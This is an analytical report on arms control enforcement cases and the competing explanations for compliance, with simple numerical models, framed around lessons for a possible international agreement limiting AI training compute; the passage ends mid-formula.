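# Why Some Arms Control Enforcement Succeeded, and What an AI Agreement Could Reproduce

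## What counts as an enforcement success

Arms control limits states' weapons by agreement, and disarmament eliminates a whole class of them. Enforcement means punishing a government, rewarding it, or taking the forbidden items away so that it keeps such a commitment or returns to it after a breach. Since the late 1980s, a few governments have given up weapons or kept to strict limits under outside scrutiny: South Africa, Libya, Syria (for the chemical weapons it admitted to having), Iran between 2015 and 2018, and the United States and the Soviet Union under two missile treaties. People who study these cases agree on most of the facts but not on the causes, and several of the cases look worse at the end of 2026 than they did ten years earlier.

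Outright breaches are rare. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement*, a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), judged that the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "largely work". But as Dunworth (2019) points out in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, the vast majority of members never had stockpiles of these weapons. A high overall compliance rate is therefore poor evidence of how governments behave when they have something to give up.

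### From declaration to response

Checking a commitment takes four steps. A state makes a declaration listing its weapons, materials and sites. Inspectors compare the list with what they see. A body then makes a finding on whether the state's conduct matches its commitment. If it does not, other states may respond.

The nuclear system has an elaborate version of this. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts "safeguards", meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA (2013) says it has both the right and the obligation to verify that a state's declaration is correct (the declared items are as described) and complete (the state left nothing out).

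Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, explains how the agency handles irregularities in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020). A difference between a plant's records and what inspectors observed is a "discrepancy". If it involves a "significant quantity" of material, it becomes a possible "anomaly" and goes to the agency's Director General. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is roughly the smallest amount from which a state might make a bomb. Refusing inspectors access is also an anomaly. In every case, the state first gets a chance to explain.

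The IAEA's Board of Governors, which consists of 35 governments, makes the finding of noncompliance. In practice it also decides for itself whether to report a state to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* traces the word "shall" through each stage of the process in the agency's founding statute, from inspectors to Director General to Board to Security Council, but the standard safeguards agreement has "may" at the last stage. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, notes that the Board can report a state without finding a bomb, if the agency is unable to verify that no material went to weapons. By his count it had reported six states by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All but Romania figure in the argument about enforcement.

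In response to non-compliance, the IAEA can do little more than suspend technical help and ask for its equipment back. The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto this. Iran is the current example. The IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance in June 2025, and diplomats said then that referring it to the Council would take a second resolution, MyJoyOnline reported. That resolution passed only in September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Russia and China voted against it, and because both can veto Council action, CTV News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* described specific UN penalties as unlikely. The most forceful response had come long before that vote and from outside this procedure,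 when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA (2025) stopped its verification work in Iran when the attacks began, which interrupted the inspections that any further finding would depend on.

A separate agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. It inspects factories and supervises the destruction of declared stocks. A member that suspects another of a violation can request a "challenge inspection", which can begin within 12 hours of notice and which the suspected member may not refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

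The United States and the Soviet Union verified their missile treaties themselves, without an international agency. Each side's inspectors visited the other's bases and factories, and satellites monitored much of the rest. Under the later treaty, START I, a joint commission settled disputes by consensus, so an accused state had as much say over the finding as its accuser. A party that was still unsatisfied could rearm or withdraw from the treaty.

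In 1961, the strategist Fred Iklé identified the weak point of all arms control agreements by asking what was supposed to happen after a violation was detected. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reviews his argument that detection deters a cheat only if the cheat expects to end up worse off. Iklé used the phrase "heads you lose, tails we're even" for the case where the injured side merely restores the military balance that existed before the treaty, because a cheat then gains if it gets away with the violation and loses nothing if it is caught.

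### Four yardsticks

Compliance is conduct that matches a commitment, whatever the reason for it. Costa Rica, for example, complies with the NPT without anyone forcing it to. Enforcement can also happen without compliance, as when an air strike destroys a reactor that a government meant to keep. Dunworth treats the two as a continuum, because letting inspectors in is both an act of compliance and part of how others enforce the treaty. That is reasonable in a legal account of how treaties operate, but it is less helpful for finding causes, because it can lead analysts to credit outsiders whenever a state complies.

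When people call an arms control case a success, they may mean any of four things. The simplest is elimination, which means the state got rid of the items it declared or, if the agreement set a ceiling, stayed under it. Inspectors can often verify this by counting.

Verifying that a declaration is complete is much harder, because inspectors have to show that nothing undeclared exists. The U.S. Department of Energy (2021) traces this lesson to 1991, when the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, a country already under safeguards. In 1995 the Board reaffirmed that safeguards should test completeness as well as correctness, but the agency still often cannot confirm completeness. In 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful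 use in 75 of these states, but in 61 others it could conclude this only for declared material, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Finding a secret plant usually takes intelligence capabilities that the agency lacks. According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, nobody can deal with the completeness problem effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state, which suggests that threats alone are unlikely to secure completeness.

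Success also depends on durability, meaning whether compliance lasted. An assessment of durability needs to specify the date it applies to, identify carefully who stopped complying first, and distinguish treaties that broke down from those that expired. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor. If a state destroyed its missiles under an earlier treaty, that still counts as compliance with that treaty, whatever the state built later.

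A case counts as enforcement only if it meets the causation criterion, meaning that outside action brought about the result. Judging this requires estimating what the government would have done if left alone, which inspectors cannot measure. Without causation, a case can do well on elimination, completeness and durability but provide no evidence about enforcement.

### The cases

South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices, took them apart, and joined the NPT in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme only in March 1993, and IAEA inspectors then had to reconstruct what had happened.

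After secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, let American and British teams ship out the nuclear equipment within months.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed the last of them by mid-2014.

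Under the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran agreed with the P5+1 (the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany) to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) cut the two sides' long-range missiles, bombers and warheads.

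Iraq and North Korea are the usual counterexamples. The Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm after the 1991 Gulf War, and twelve years of inspections, obstruction and sanctions ended in an invasion. North Korea froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States, but the deal collapsed in 2002 and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

| Case | What the state gave up or agreed to limit | When | Who checked |
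|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six nuclear devices | 1990–91 | IAEA, afterwards |
| Libya | Nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, longer-range missiles | From 2003; chemical destruction took over a decade | IAEA and OPCW, with American and British teams |
| Syria | Declared chemical weapons | 2013–14 for removal | OPCW, with the UN |
| Iran | Uranium enrichment and other nuclear work above agreed limits | 2015–18 | IAEA |
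| INF Treaty | All ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range | 1988–91 | American and Soviet inspectors |
| START I | Part of the long-range nuclear arsenals | 1994–2001 | Inspectors from the United States and the Soviet successor states |
| Iraq (comparison) | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, longer-range missiles | 1991–2003 | IAEA and two UN commissions |
| North Korea (comparison) | Plutonium production | 1994–2002 | IAEA |

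### The selection problem

This report includes comparison cases because looking only at successes cannot show why they succeeded. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed that researchers who pick cases by their outcome reach different conclusions from those who do not. Even if every success involved threats, threats alone could not explain the successes, because Iraq and North Korea, two of the comparison cases, also faced threats and sanctions. Rewards alone could not explain them either, since the United States offered North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors.

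Governments choose which commitments to make, which creates a subtler bias. Heinonen notes that none of the eight states whose non-compliance came before the IAEA Board had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. This could be because the protocol deters cheating or because governments with something to hide do not sign it.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives the best-known version of this argument. It responds to scholars who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. The paper compares this reasoning to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still play cleanly if it switches to easier pieces, and states likewise tend to sign treaties that demand little. The SALT II agreement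 of 1979, for instance, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and his co-authors therefore judge a treaty by its "depth", the distance between what it requires and what the state would have done anyway.

They also explained why deeper agreements should need stronger enforcement. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. Each gains from the deal but can temporarily gain more by cheating, and deeper cuts increase that temptation faster than the benefit of the deal. The treaty holds only if a cheater loses at least as much from the punishment as it gains by cheating. A 5 percent cut holds if the other side answers a violation with two periods of high tariffs. The deepest cut that any punishment can sustain is about 37 percent, and it requires permanent retaliation. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but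 arms agreements should also need harsher punishments for cheating as states give up more.

The INF Treaty and START I are hard to reconcile with this view, as its proponents admit. START I cut delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, with no formal penalties for cheating. They reply that the treaties may have required less change than they appear to, because the baseline is what the Soviet Union would have done without them, and the Soviet system was disappearing. That may be right, but it is also convenient for their view, since nobody can observe the arsenal a surviving Soviet Union would have kept.

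Statistical studies have not settled whether treaties themselves cause states to comply. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) asked whether states comply because they signed or because of the conditions that led them to sign. *The constraining power of international treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005) replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not disprove constraint. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies of the NPT with differing results.

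Inspected agreements are an unusual group. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) classifies 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and finds that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure the other side without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. The states in the table may be, in part, those that could allow inspection without endangering their security.

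South Africa fits least well because enforcement presupposes a commitment, and the country had not yet joined the NPT when it dismantled its devices. Its safeguards agreement dates from September 1991, and the IAEA's members asked that year for a check on whether its nuclear inventory was complete, as the Belfer Center recounts. Inspectors were well into that check when de Klerk made his announcement, which complicated their work, according to von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos of the agency's safeguards department. *South Africa* (1993), a note from the month of the announcement, records the government's claim that it had by then destroyed every component of the weapons programme, including the drawings and software. The case is good evidence of how far inspectors can test a cooperative government's account after the fact. It is doubtful evidence that outsiders can make a government disarm,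 and any outside influence did not work through the treaty.

An international AI agreement might cap training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or limit the stock of specialised chips that supply it. Researchers designing such agreements study these cases because AI, like nuclear and chemical technology, has both civilian and military uses. Wasil and his co-authors studied the IAEA, the OPCW and the START treaties, and concluded that an AI agreement would probably also have to depend on effective verification.

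## Pressure and prior willingness as explanations

Some scholars attribute disarmament to pressure. They think governments that disarmed would usually have kept the weapon if left alone, and gave it up because threats, sanctions or force made keeping it worse than giving it up. Others attribute disarmament to prior willingness. They think these governments no longer wanted the weapon, or had never wanted it much, and that threats made little difference.

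### The case for pressure

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses threats to stop someone from starting something, from threats meant to make someone act or undo what they have done. He coined the word "compellence" for this second kind, which includes threatening a state to make it disarm. He thought compellence was usually harder, because the government has to change course publicly and by a deadline, while a government that gives in to a deterrent threat does nothing and can deny that it ever had other plans.

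The political scientist Alexander George studied the narrower practice of using threats or a little force to make an opponent stop or reverse something without going to war, which he called coercive diplomacy. With David Hall and William Simons, he compared American attempts in Laos, Cuba and Vietnam in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1971). The target had to believe the threat and feel that time was short, but George also put great weight on motivation. Coercion tends to work when the coercing side cares more about its demand than the target cares about resisting, so even this theory of pressure depends partly on what the target wants. The balance of motivation depends in turn partly on how much the coercer asks for. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States demanded the removal of Soviet missiles but not of Fidel Castro, and offered a pledge not to invade.

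Pauly (2025) reports in *The Art of Coercion* that American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. He blames this largely on the "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat believable also make the target doubt that compliance will spare it. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the record of sanctions against nuclear programmes seems poor because the usual count leaves out the successes.

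Miller argues that the American threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress committed the United States to sanctioning states that took certain steps towards a bomb. Governments that relied on American trade, aid or troops then had a strong reason not to start a weapons programme, so the sanctions Washington actually imposed fell mostly on governments with few such ties, which they could hurt least. The threat of sanctions could therefore prevent many programmes even if sanctions failed almost every time they were imposed. Miller tested this on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, on his own data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and in case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

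In *Roundtable XI-9*, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) debated the book that grew out of this work, and Miller replied. By the book's count, sanctions stopped a programme already under way in only three of 22 cases. The evidence for deterrence is the fall in new programmes. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries started one between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple had done so since. Miller also argues that imposed sanctions should work when they come as a surprise. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before the new laws and had not expected punishment. Iran and Iraq had expected American sanctions but faced much broader international ones.

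Two other changes in the 1970s might each explain the fall. The NPT came into force in 1970, and a few years later the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Miller has a good reply. He points out that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force. He also argues that export controls should have affected all buyers, yet the countries that stopped starting programmes were those firmly aligned with the United States. He has a weaker answer to Julia Macdonald, a reviewer who objected that he mostly infers what governments thought of American threats from what they then did. A state may believe a threat and defy it anyway, or comply for other reasons. Miller agreed that the book needed more evidence from inside the target governments, and pointed to the shortage of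 declassified documents.

Miller's best evidence concerns states that depended on the United States and never started a nuclear weapons program. Libya, Iran, Iraq and North Korea did not depend on it much. If Miller is right, American sanctions alone should have failed against them, so the deals that Libya and Iran eventually made must have had some further cause, whether wider sanctions, the threat of force, or a government that had come to want nuclear weapons less.

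### The case for prior willingness

Solingen (1994) argued in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* that external dangers could not explain when countries such as South Korea and Taiwan changed their nuclear policies, because those dangers had stayed much the same for thirty years. Superpower protection did not explain the changes either. Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa turned away from nuclear weapons without it, while North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Israel continued their programmes despite superpower commitments.

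Solingen argued that governing coalitions that wanted to open their economies were more likely to accept nuclear limits than nationalist or religiously radical coalitions that wanted to keep the world economy out. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of her later book *Nuclear Logics*, she explains that leaders who plan to stay in power through growth and trade have much more to lose economically, politically and in reputation by acquiring a bomb than leaders who reject the world economy.

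Solingen and Miller disagree about whether superpower pressure was constant. Solingen lists "unrelenting pressure" from the two superpowers among the constants of the period, and a constant cannot explain why policies changed. Miller argues that American pressure varied, since Washington handled proliferation case by case before China's nuclear test in 1964 and its sanctions threats became credible only after 1976. If he is right, Solingen set pressure aside as an explanation too quickly. But Jayita Sarkar, another of the reviewers Saunders and colleagues brought together, doubts that American policy was consistent even after 1976, since Washington overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme while it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

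Miller and Solingen roughly agree on which states pursued nuclear weapons. Miller finds that since the late 1970s only "insulated, inward-looking regimes" have done so, which Solingen would also predict. A trading government that stays away from nuclear weapons may fear losing the American market, or it may have no use for the weapons, and its conduct will look the same from outside in either case. Solingen's mechanism also includes some of Miller's, because other states would impose some of the costs that outward-looking leaders want to avoid.

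Jacques Hymans's *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) traces the decision to build nuclear weapons to how individual leaders see their nation. He analysed speeches by leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India to see how they compared their own nation with its main rival. Those who wanted the bomb were what he calls "oppositional nationalists", who saw the rival as implacably hostile and their own nation as at least its equal. They felt an urgent need for the weapon out of fear, and their pride made them think they could get it. Such leaders are rare, so most capable states never decide to build the bomb, with or without threats. A change of leader can also end a programme. That fits South Africa, which dismantled its devices under a new president, better than Libya, where the same leader pursued the weapons and gave them up.

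### The same disagreement about treaties

International lawyers and political scientists have had a parallel argument about why states keep treaties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) makes the best-known case that states generally intend to comply. It argues that governments have limited time, so once they adopt a rule, their officials follow it by routine rather than repeatedly recalculating whether compliance serves their interests. States need not sign treaties that do not suit them, and years of negotiation also shape what they see as their interests. Officials also feel bound by law. When states do fall short, the cause is often an ambiguous text or a lack of capacity. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and if breaches are widespread, the original bargain was probably a bad one.

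They acknowledge that this is an assumption, chosen because it is useful to people who draft and run treaties. Nobody can measure how often states comply in general. They ask how to score Iraq's compliance, since it consistently respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but deny that it proves much about more demanding agreements. The political scientist Robert Keohane surveyed two centuries of American foreign policy and found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment was inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of whether to keep it. Chayes and Chayes cite this finding, but it is consistent with both views, since it could mean either that Americans are very faithful to their promises or that they seldom make inconvenient ones.

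Treaties that demand more provide a better test. The Washington Naval Treaty, in force from 1923, was ambitious for its time and was violated many times. Two American aircraft carriers displaced close to 36,000 tons, over the limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser Atago was 20 percent over its announced size. (Downs and his co-authors also list the battleship Yamato, but Japan laid that ship down in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed.) Vague drafting does not explain why these ships were too heavy. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they deepened their commitments. Under the old rules, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, whereas the World Trade Organization adopts rulings automatically unless every member objects.

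Both sides cite oil pollution from tankers as evidence. Under rules dating from 1954, tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. From 1978 a new agreement required them to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Supporters of the managerial approach credit the rule's better design. Downs and his colleagues point out that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator some $20,000 a day. But the new rule was easier to check and also carried a heavier penalty. Because these changes came together, the case cannot show which of them improved compliance.

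Each side also concedes something to the other. To show the force of legal obligation, Chayes and Chayes argue that a Soviet missile defence system built in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have provoked a hostile American reaction "across the board", far beyond the response to the same system built legally. That reaction would be a penalty, even if its source was moral. Downs and colleagues say that new technology, changing prices, domestic transitions and new ideas have produced more compliance than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. They object that policymakers know something about penalties but do not know how to bring about these other changes. Their concession gives considerable support to prior willingness as an explanation of past compliance.

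### An illustrative model

A little arithmetic shows why the argument is so hard to settle. Suppose a government must choose between keeping a weapon and giving it up. The weapon is worth V to it. If it keeps the weapon, other states punish it with probability t, at a cost of P, so defiance is worth V − tP. If it complies, it receives a reward R with probability r, but may suffer the punishment anyway, with probability q. Compliance is then worth rR − qP. The government complies when the second amount is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

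(t − q)P + rR > V

The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real government. P is 100, and there is no reward or punishment after compliance, so R and q are both zero. A government that values the weapon at 30 complies only if t is above 0.3, and one that values it at 10 complies if t is above 0.1. The comparison starts with a government for which V is 30 and t is 0.2, then changes one number at a time.

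| | Value of the weapon (V) | Chance of punishment (t) | Expected punishment (tP) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 0.2 | 20 | Keeps the weapon |
| Stronger threat | 30 | 0.4 | 40 | Complies |
| Weaker wish | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | Complies |

Inspectors would see the same dismantled weapon in the last two rows. In the bottom row the threat is still necessary, because without it the government would keep a weapon worth 10 to it. But the threat was there all along, and the government's wish for the weapon is what changed. The question of whether pressure "caused" the outcome has no single answer in that row, and some of the real disputes may be of this kind.

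The same arithmetic reproduces Miller's selection effect. Suppose two governments each value a bomb at 20 and expect punishment with probability 0.3. One depends on the United States and would lose 100, so its expected loss is 30 and it never starts. The other would lose only 15, so it starts, and it continues even when sanctions become certain because 15 is less than 20. Anyone who counts only imposed sanctions will see the second government, which is a failure, and miss the first, which was deterred. If other countries join the sanctions and raise the second government's loss to 40, it has reason to stop.

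Rewards and threats enter the inequality in the same way, as Andrew Coe argues in the debate that Saunders and colleagues published. He adds that a reward works only if the state would not get it anyway. He thinks American offers to France and Pakistan failed because both states would have got the rewards regardless.

The model leaves out the possibility that a threat changes how much a government wants the weapon. States often seek nuclear weapons because they fear an enemy, and as Pauly observes, they are especially reluctant to give them up when that enemy makes the threats. Raising t can therefore also raise V, so a harsher threat may achieve less than the table suggests.

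### Evidence that could tell them apart

Pauly counts only about 21 occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That is too few to settle the matter with averages, so the evidence has to come from within each case.

Evidence about timing is the easiest to obtain. If pressure caused the decision, it should follow a new or more believable threat, and if prior willingness did, it should follow a new leader, a new coalition or the end of a danger. But governments anticipate threats, so a decision that predates a formal threat may still be a response to it. Matthew Fuhrmann, reviewing Miller's book, compares sanctions to interest rates, since share prices often move before a central bank announces a change because investors expect it. Bell (2023) argues in *The End of Inhibition* that American leverage over would-be nuclear states is eroding,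 which may provide a reverse test. If Miller is right, some governments that once held back should start programmes as that happens, even where the same kind of coalition stays in power.

Internal records, where they exist, are much better evidence than public explanations, because a leader who backs down wants the decision to look voluntary and the government that threatened him wants the credit. Minutes point to pressure if they show officials working out what sanctions would cost, and to a weaker desire for the weapon if they show officials complaining that it is expensive or useless. Historians rarely have such records, but Pauly was able to use the South African archives and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings.

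Offers made before the threat are especially informative because they put an upper limit on V. If a government offers, under no threat, to trade its weapon for a benefit worth 15, the weapon is worth less than 15 to it. If it gives up the weapon after a later threat, it was probably already willing to trade it. But if it refused a generous offer before the threat and accepted a less generous one afterward, the threat probably changed its decision. An offer is weaker evidence of prior willingness if the government was already under sanctions when it made the offer, as Libya was for years before 2003, because the earlier pressure may have prompted it.

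## Assurances, great-power agreement and inspectable limits as explanations

The argument over pressure and prior willingness is about how much a government wants its weapon and how much it fears punishment for keeping it. The compliance inequality has another term, q, the chance that a government gives up the weapon and is punished anyway. Pauly found that fear of this outcome blocked agreement more often than weak threats did in the four nuclear cases he studied.

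### The assurance dilemma

A threat meant to change someone's behaviour implies a promise that the harm will not follow if they comply. Pauly calls this promise coercive assurance and distinguishes it from a reward because it withholds a harm rather than adding a benefit. By that definition, lifting sanctions after a state complies fulfils an assurance, although most writers would call it an inducement.

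The Cuban missile crisis shows why the distinction matters. The United States pledged not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey. Pauly cites the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who found in Russian archives that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was preparing to accept the American terms even if the missiles stayed in Turkey. If so, the pledge was enough without the reward.

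A stronger threat can weaken the promise not to punish a target that complies. This dilemma can arise in two ways. A stronger army makes an attack more likely if the target refuses to disarm, but it also makes an attack easier after the target has disarmed. A coercer can also lose control of the punishment, as when Congress wrote sanctions on Russia into law in 2017 and limited the president's power to lift them.

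Without a reward, the compliance inequality simplifies to (t − q)P > V. The table keeps the loss from punishment, P, at 100 and the value of the weapon, V, at 30.

| | Punishment if it defies (t) | Punishment if it complies (q) | (t − q)P | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20 | Defies |
| Stronger threat, weaker promise | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20 | Defies |
| Same threat, stronger promise | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 | Complies |

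In the second row, the coercer's threat is much more believable, but the coercer gains nothing because complying has become more dangerous by the same amount. A harsher punishment can still work, but only while q is lower than t. If P doubles to 200 at the starting point, the left side rises to 40 and the government complies, despite a 30 percent chance of betrayal. Pauly calls this a "concession gamble," in which governments accept more risk of betrayal to escape a worse punishment.

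The WannaCry attack of 2017 came close to that limit. Hackers linked to North Korea locked 230,000 computers and demanded a few hundred dollars from each owner, but gave victims little reason to think paying would restore their files. After a week, about 300 had paid.

Some coercers intend to attack no matter what the target does. Pauly is more interested in those who sincerely promise not to attack a target that complies, and he gives three reasons why a target might still fear them, each with a remedy.

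Assurances can fail when the coercer has several demands and a single punishment. A state that gives up its weapons may remain under sanctions for its human rights record. New disputes can also deny it relief. In September 2023 Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its own oil money. Before Iran had used any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States persuaded Qatar to freeze the funds again. The remedy is to attach a separate penalty to each demand, so that the coercer can lift one and keep the others.

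The target may also fear "spoilers", meaning other governments or domestic rivals who want more than the coercer does and can punish the target on their own. The coercer can win them over, compensate them or keep them out of the talks. Finally, a confession may reveal something new and lead the coercer to demand more. Pauly recommends that the coercer show the target what the coercer's intelligence services already know, so that admitting it reveals nothing new.

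Coercers seem to neglect assurances. Pauly counted an average of thirteen threats for every assurance in the U.S. National Security Strategies published since 1987. He links this neglect to coercion's poor record, an average success rate of about 35 percent across the major studies.

His own count of nuclear cases is very different. Of 21 attempts to coerce a government over a nuclear weapons programme, 15 (71 percent) succeeded. He credits this partly to the inventive ways coercers reassured their targets, though he does not treat the rate itself as evidence for his theory. He also defines success generously, as any real nuclear concession, even a temporary one such as closing a plant or admitting inspectors, so Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1994 both count.

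For his case studies, Pauly wanted governments that had run a serious weapons programme, come under pressure to end it and eventually complied, preferably with internal records available. He chose South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, with the United States as a main coercer in each. He then compared each government's compliance with its own earlier refusals. This partly answers Geddes's objection to choosing cases by their outcome, because each case includes periods when coercion failed. It is less useful for learning how often governments refuse despite good assurances, since all four conceded at some point.

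Assurances given shortly before a government announces that it will give up its weapon may not have caused the decision, because a government that has already lost interest in its weapon will start asking for guarantees. Pauly also reports that Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 under severe threats, when nobody was trying to reassure it. He considers this a partial concession and a gamble, which is reasonable, but it means that deliberate reassurance is not always necessary.

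### Great powers that gain from limiting others

Pauly argues that each new member of a coalition makes the threat stronger but might punish the target even after it complies. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that restraint would not have been widespread without a coalition of the superpowers.

Scholars had described the NPT either as a grand bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb in exchange for benefits, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman combine the two views in a game-theoretic model in which most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and comply willingly. A few states want the bomb regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them, which is feasible only because there are so few.

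The superpowers also had to act together, which shared the burden and stopped either from exploiting the other's restraint. Elisabeth Roehrlich notes in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) that Coe and Vaynman called this "collusion" because the two sides reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted to the disadvantage of particular states.

The superpowers colluded out of self-interest. Until well into the 1960s, each saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. But once France and China had the bomb, they became difficult allies for Washington and Moscow respectively, and both superpowers decided that enforcement was worth the burden. Coe and Vaynman tested this theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the treaty. They found support for it and concluded that the treaty had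 substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

Great-power agreement can affect almost every term of the inequality. It raises t and P, because the target has no other protector or supplier to turn to. It may lower V, since a government needs the bomb less if it expects the great powers to keep its rivals from getting one. It could push q either way. Pauly points out that a partner with milder demands may honour the deal even when another member breaks it, which limits the damage from the breach. An explanation this flexible is hard to refute, but one could test it against Miller's account of the fall in new nuclear programmes after the 1970s. If American sanctions threats were responsible, restraint should appear mainly among states that depended on the United States, whereas collusion should have produced it among Soviet clients too.

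The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in the forum, doubts that troublesome allies caused the collusion. He thinks that once the Soviet Union reached rough nuclear parity, the superpowers had to stabilise Europe, and that Moscow cared far more about West Germany than about China. He cites a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said the treaty was directed against West Germany and thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow refrained from criticising it. Washington made similar exceptions for Israel, South Africa and Pakistan.

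Nuti's objection concerns where the agreement came from, so joint pressure may still have worked once the superpowers agreed. But his examples suggest that they agreed only about some states, and only while they wanted nothing more urgent from the state in question. Great-power agreement may therefore depend more on circumstances than on a government's choice.

Agreement may also have been easier between two great powers than among three. Over thirty states have explored nuclear weapons and only nine have them today, but *Durable Institution Under Fire* raises the possibility that this success was a product of the Cold War. Julia Macdonald, who also reviewed the theory for Maddux and Macdonald, asks whether China would share the Soviet Union's desire to collude. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes great-power competition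 as already eroding the nonproliferation system, and the Russian and Chinese votes in September 2026 against reporting Iran fit that description.

### What a state can afford to show

Fear of cheating is the usual explanation for why governments often fail to agree on arms limits that would benefit them all. Coe and Vaynman (2019) reply in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see rearmament as soon as it began and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Meanwhile, both would save the cost of an arms race.

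The obstacle is that inspections can reveal more than whether a government is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Monitoring thorough enough to deter cheating may therefore reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. This resembles the assurance dilemma, in which a government also fears what others will do to it after it complies, but here the danger comes from proving compliance.

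Their condition for deterring secret cheating, leaving out the discounting of future gains, is roughly:

[a + d(1 − a)]S ≥ aG − c

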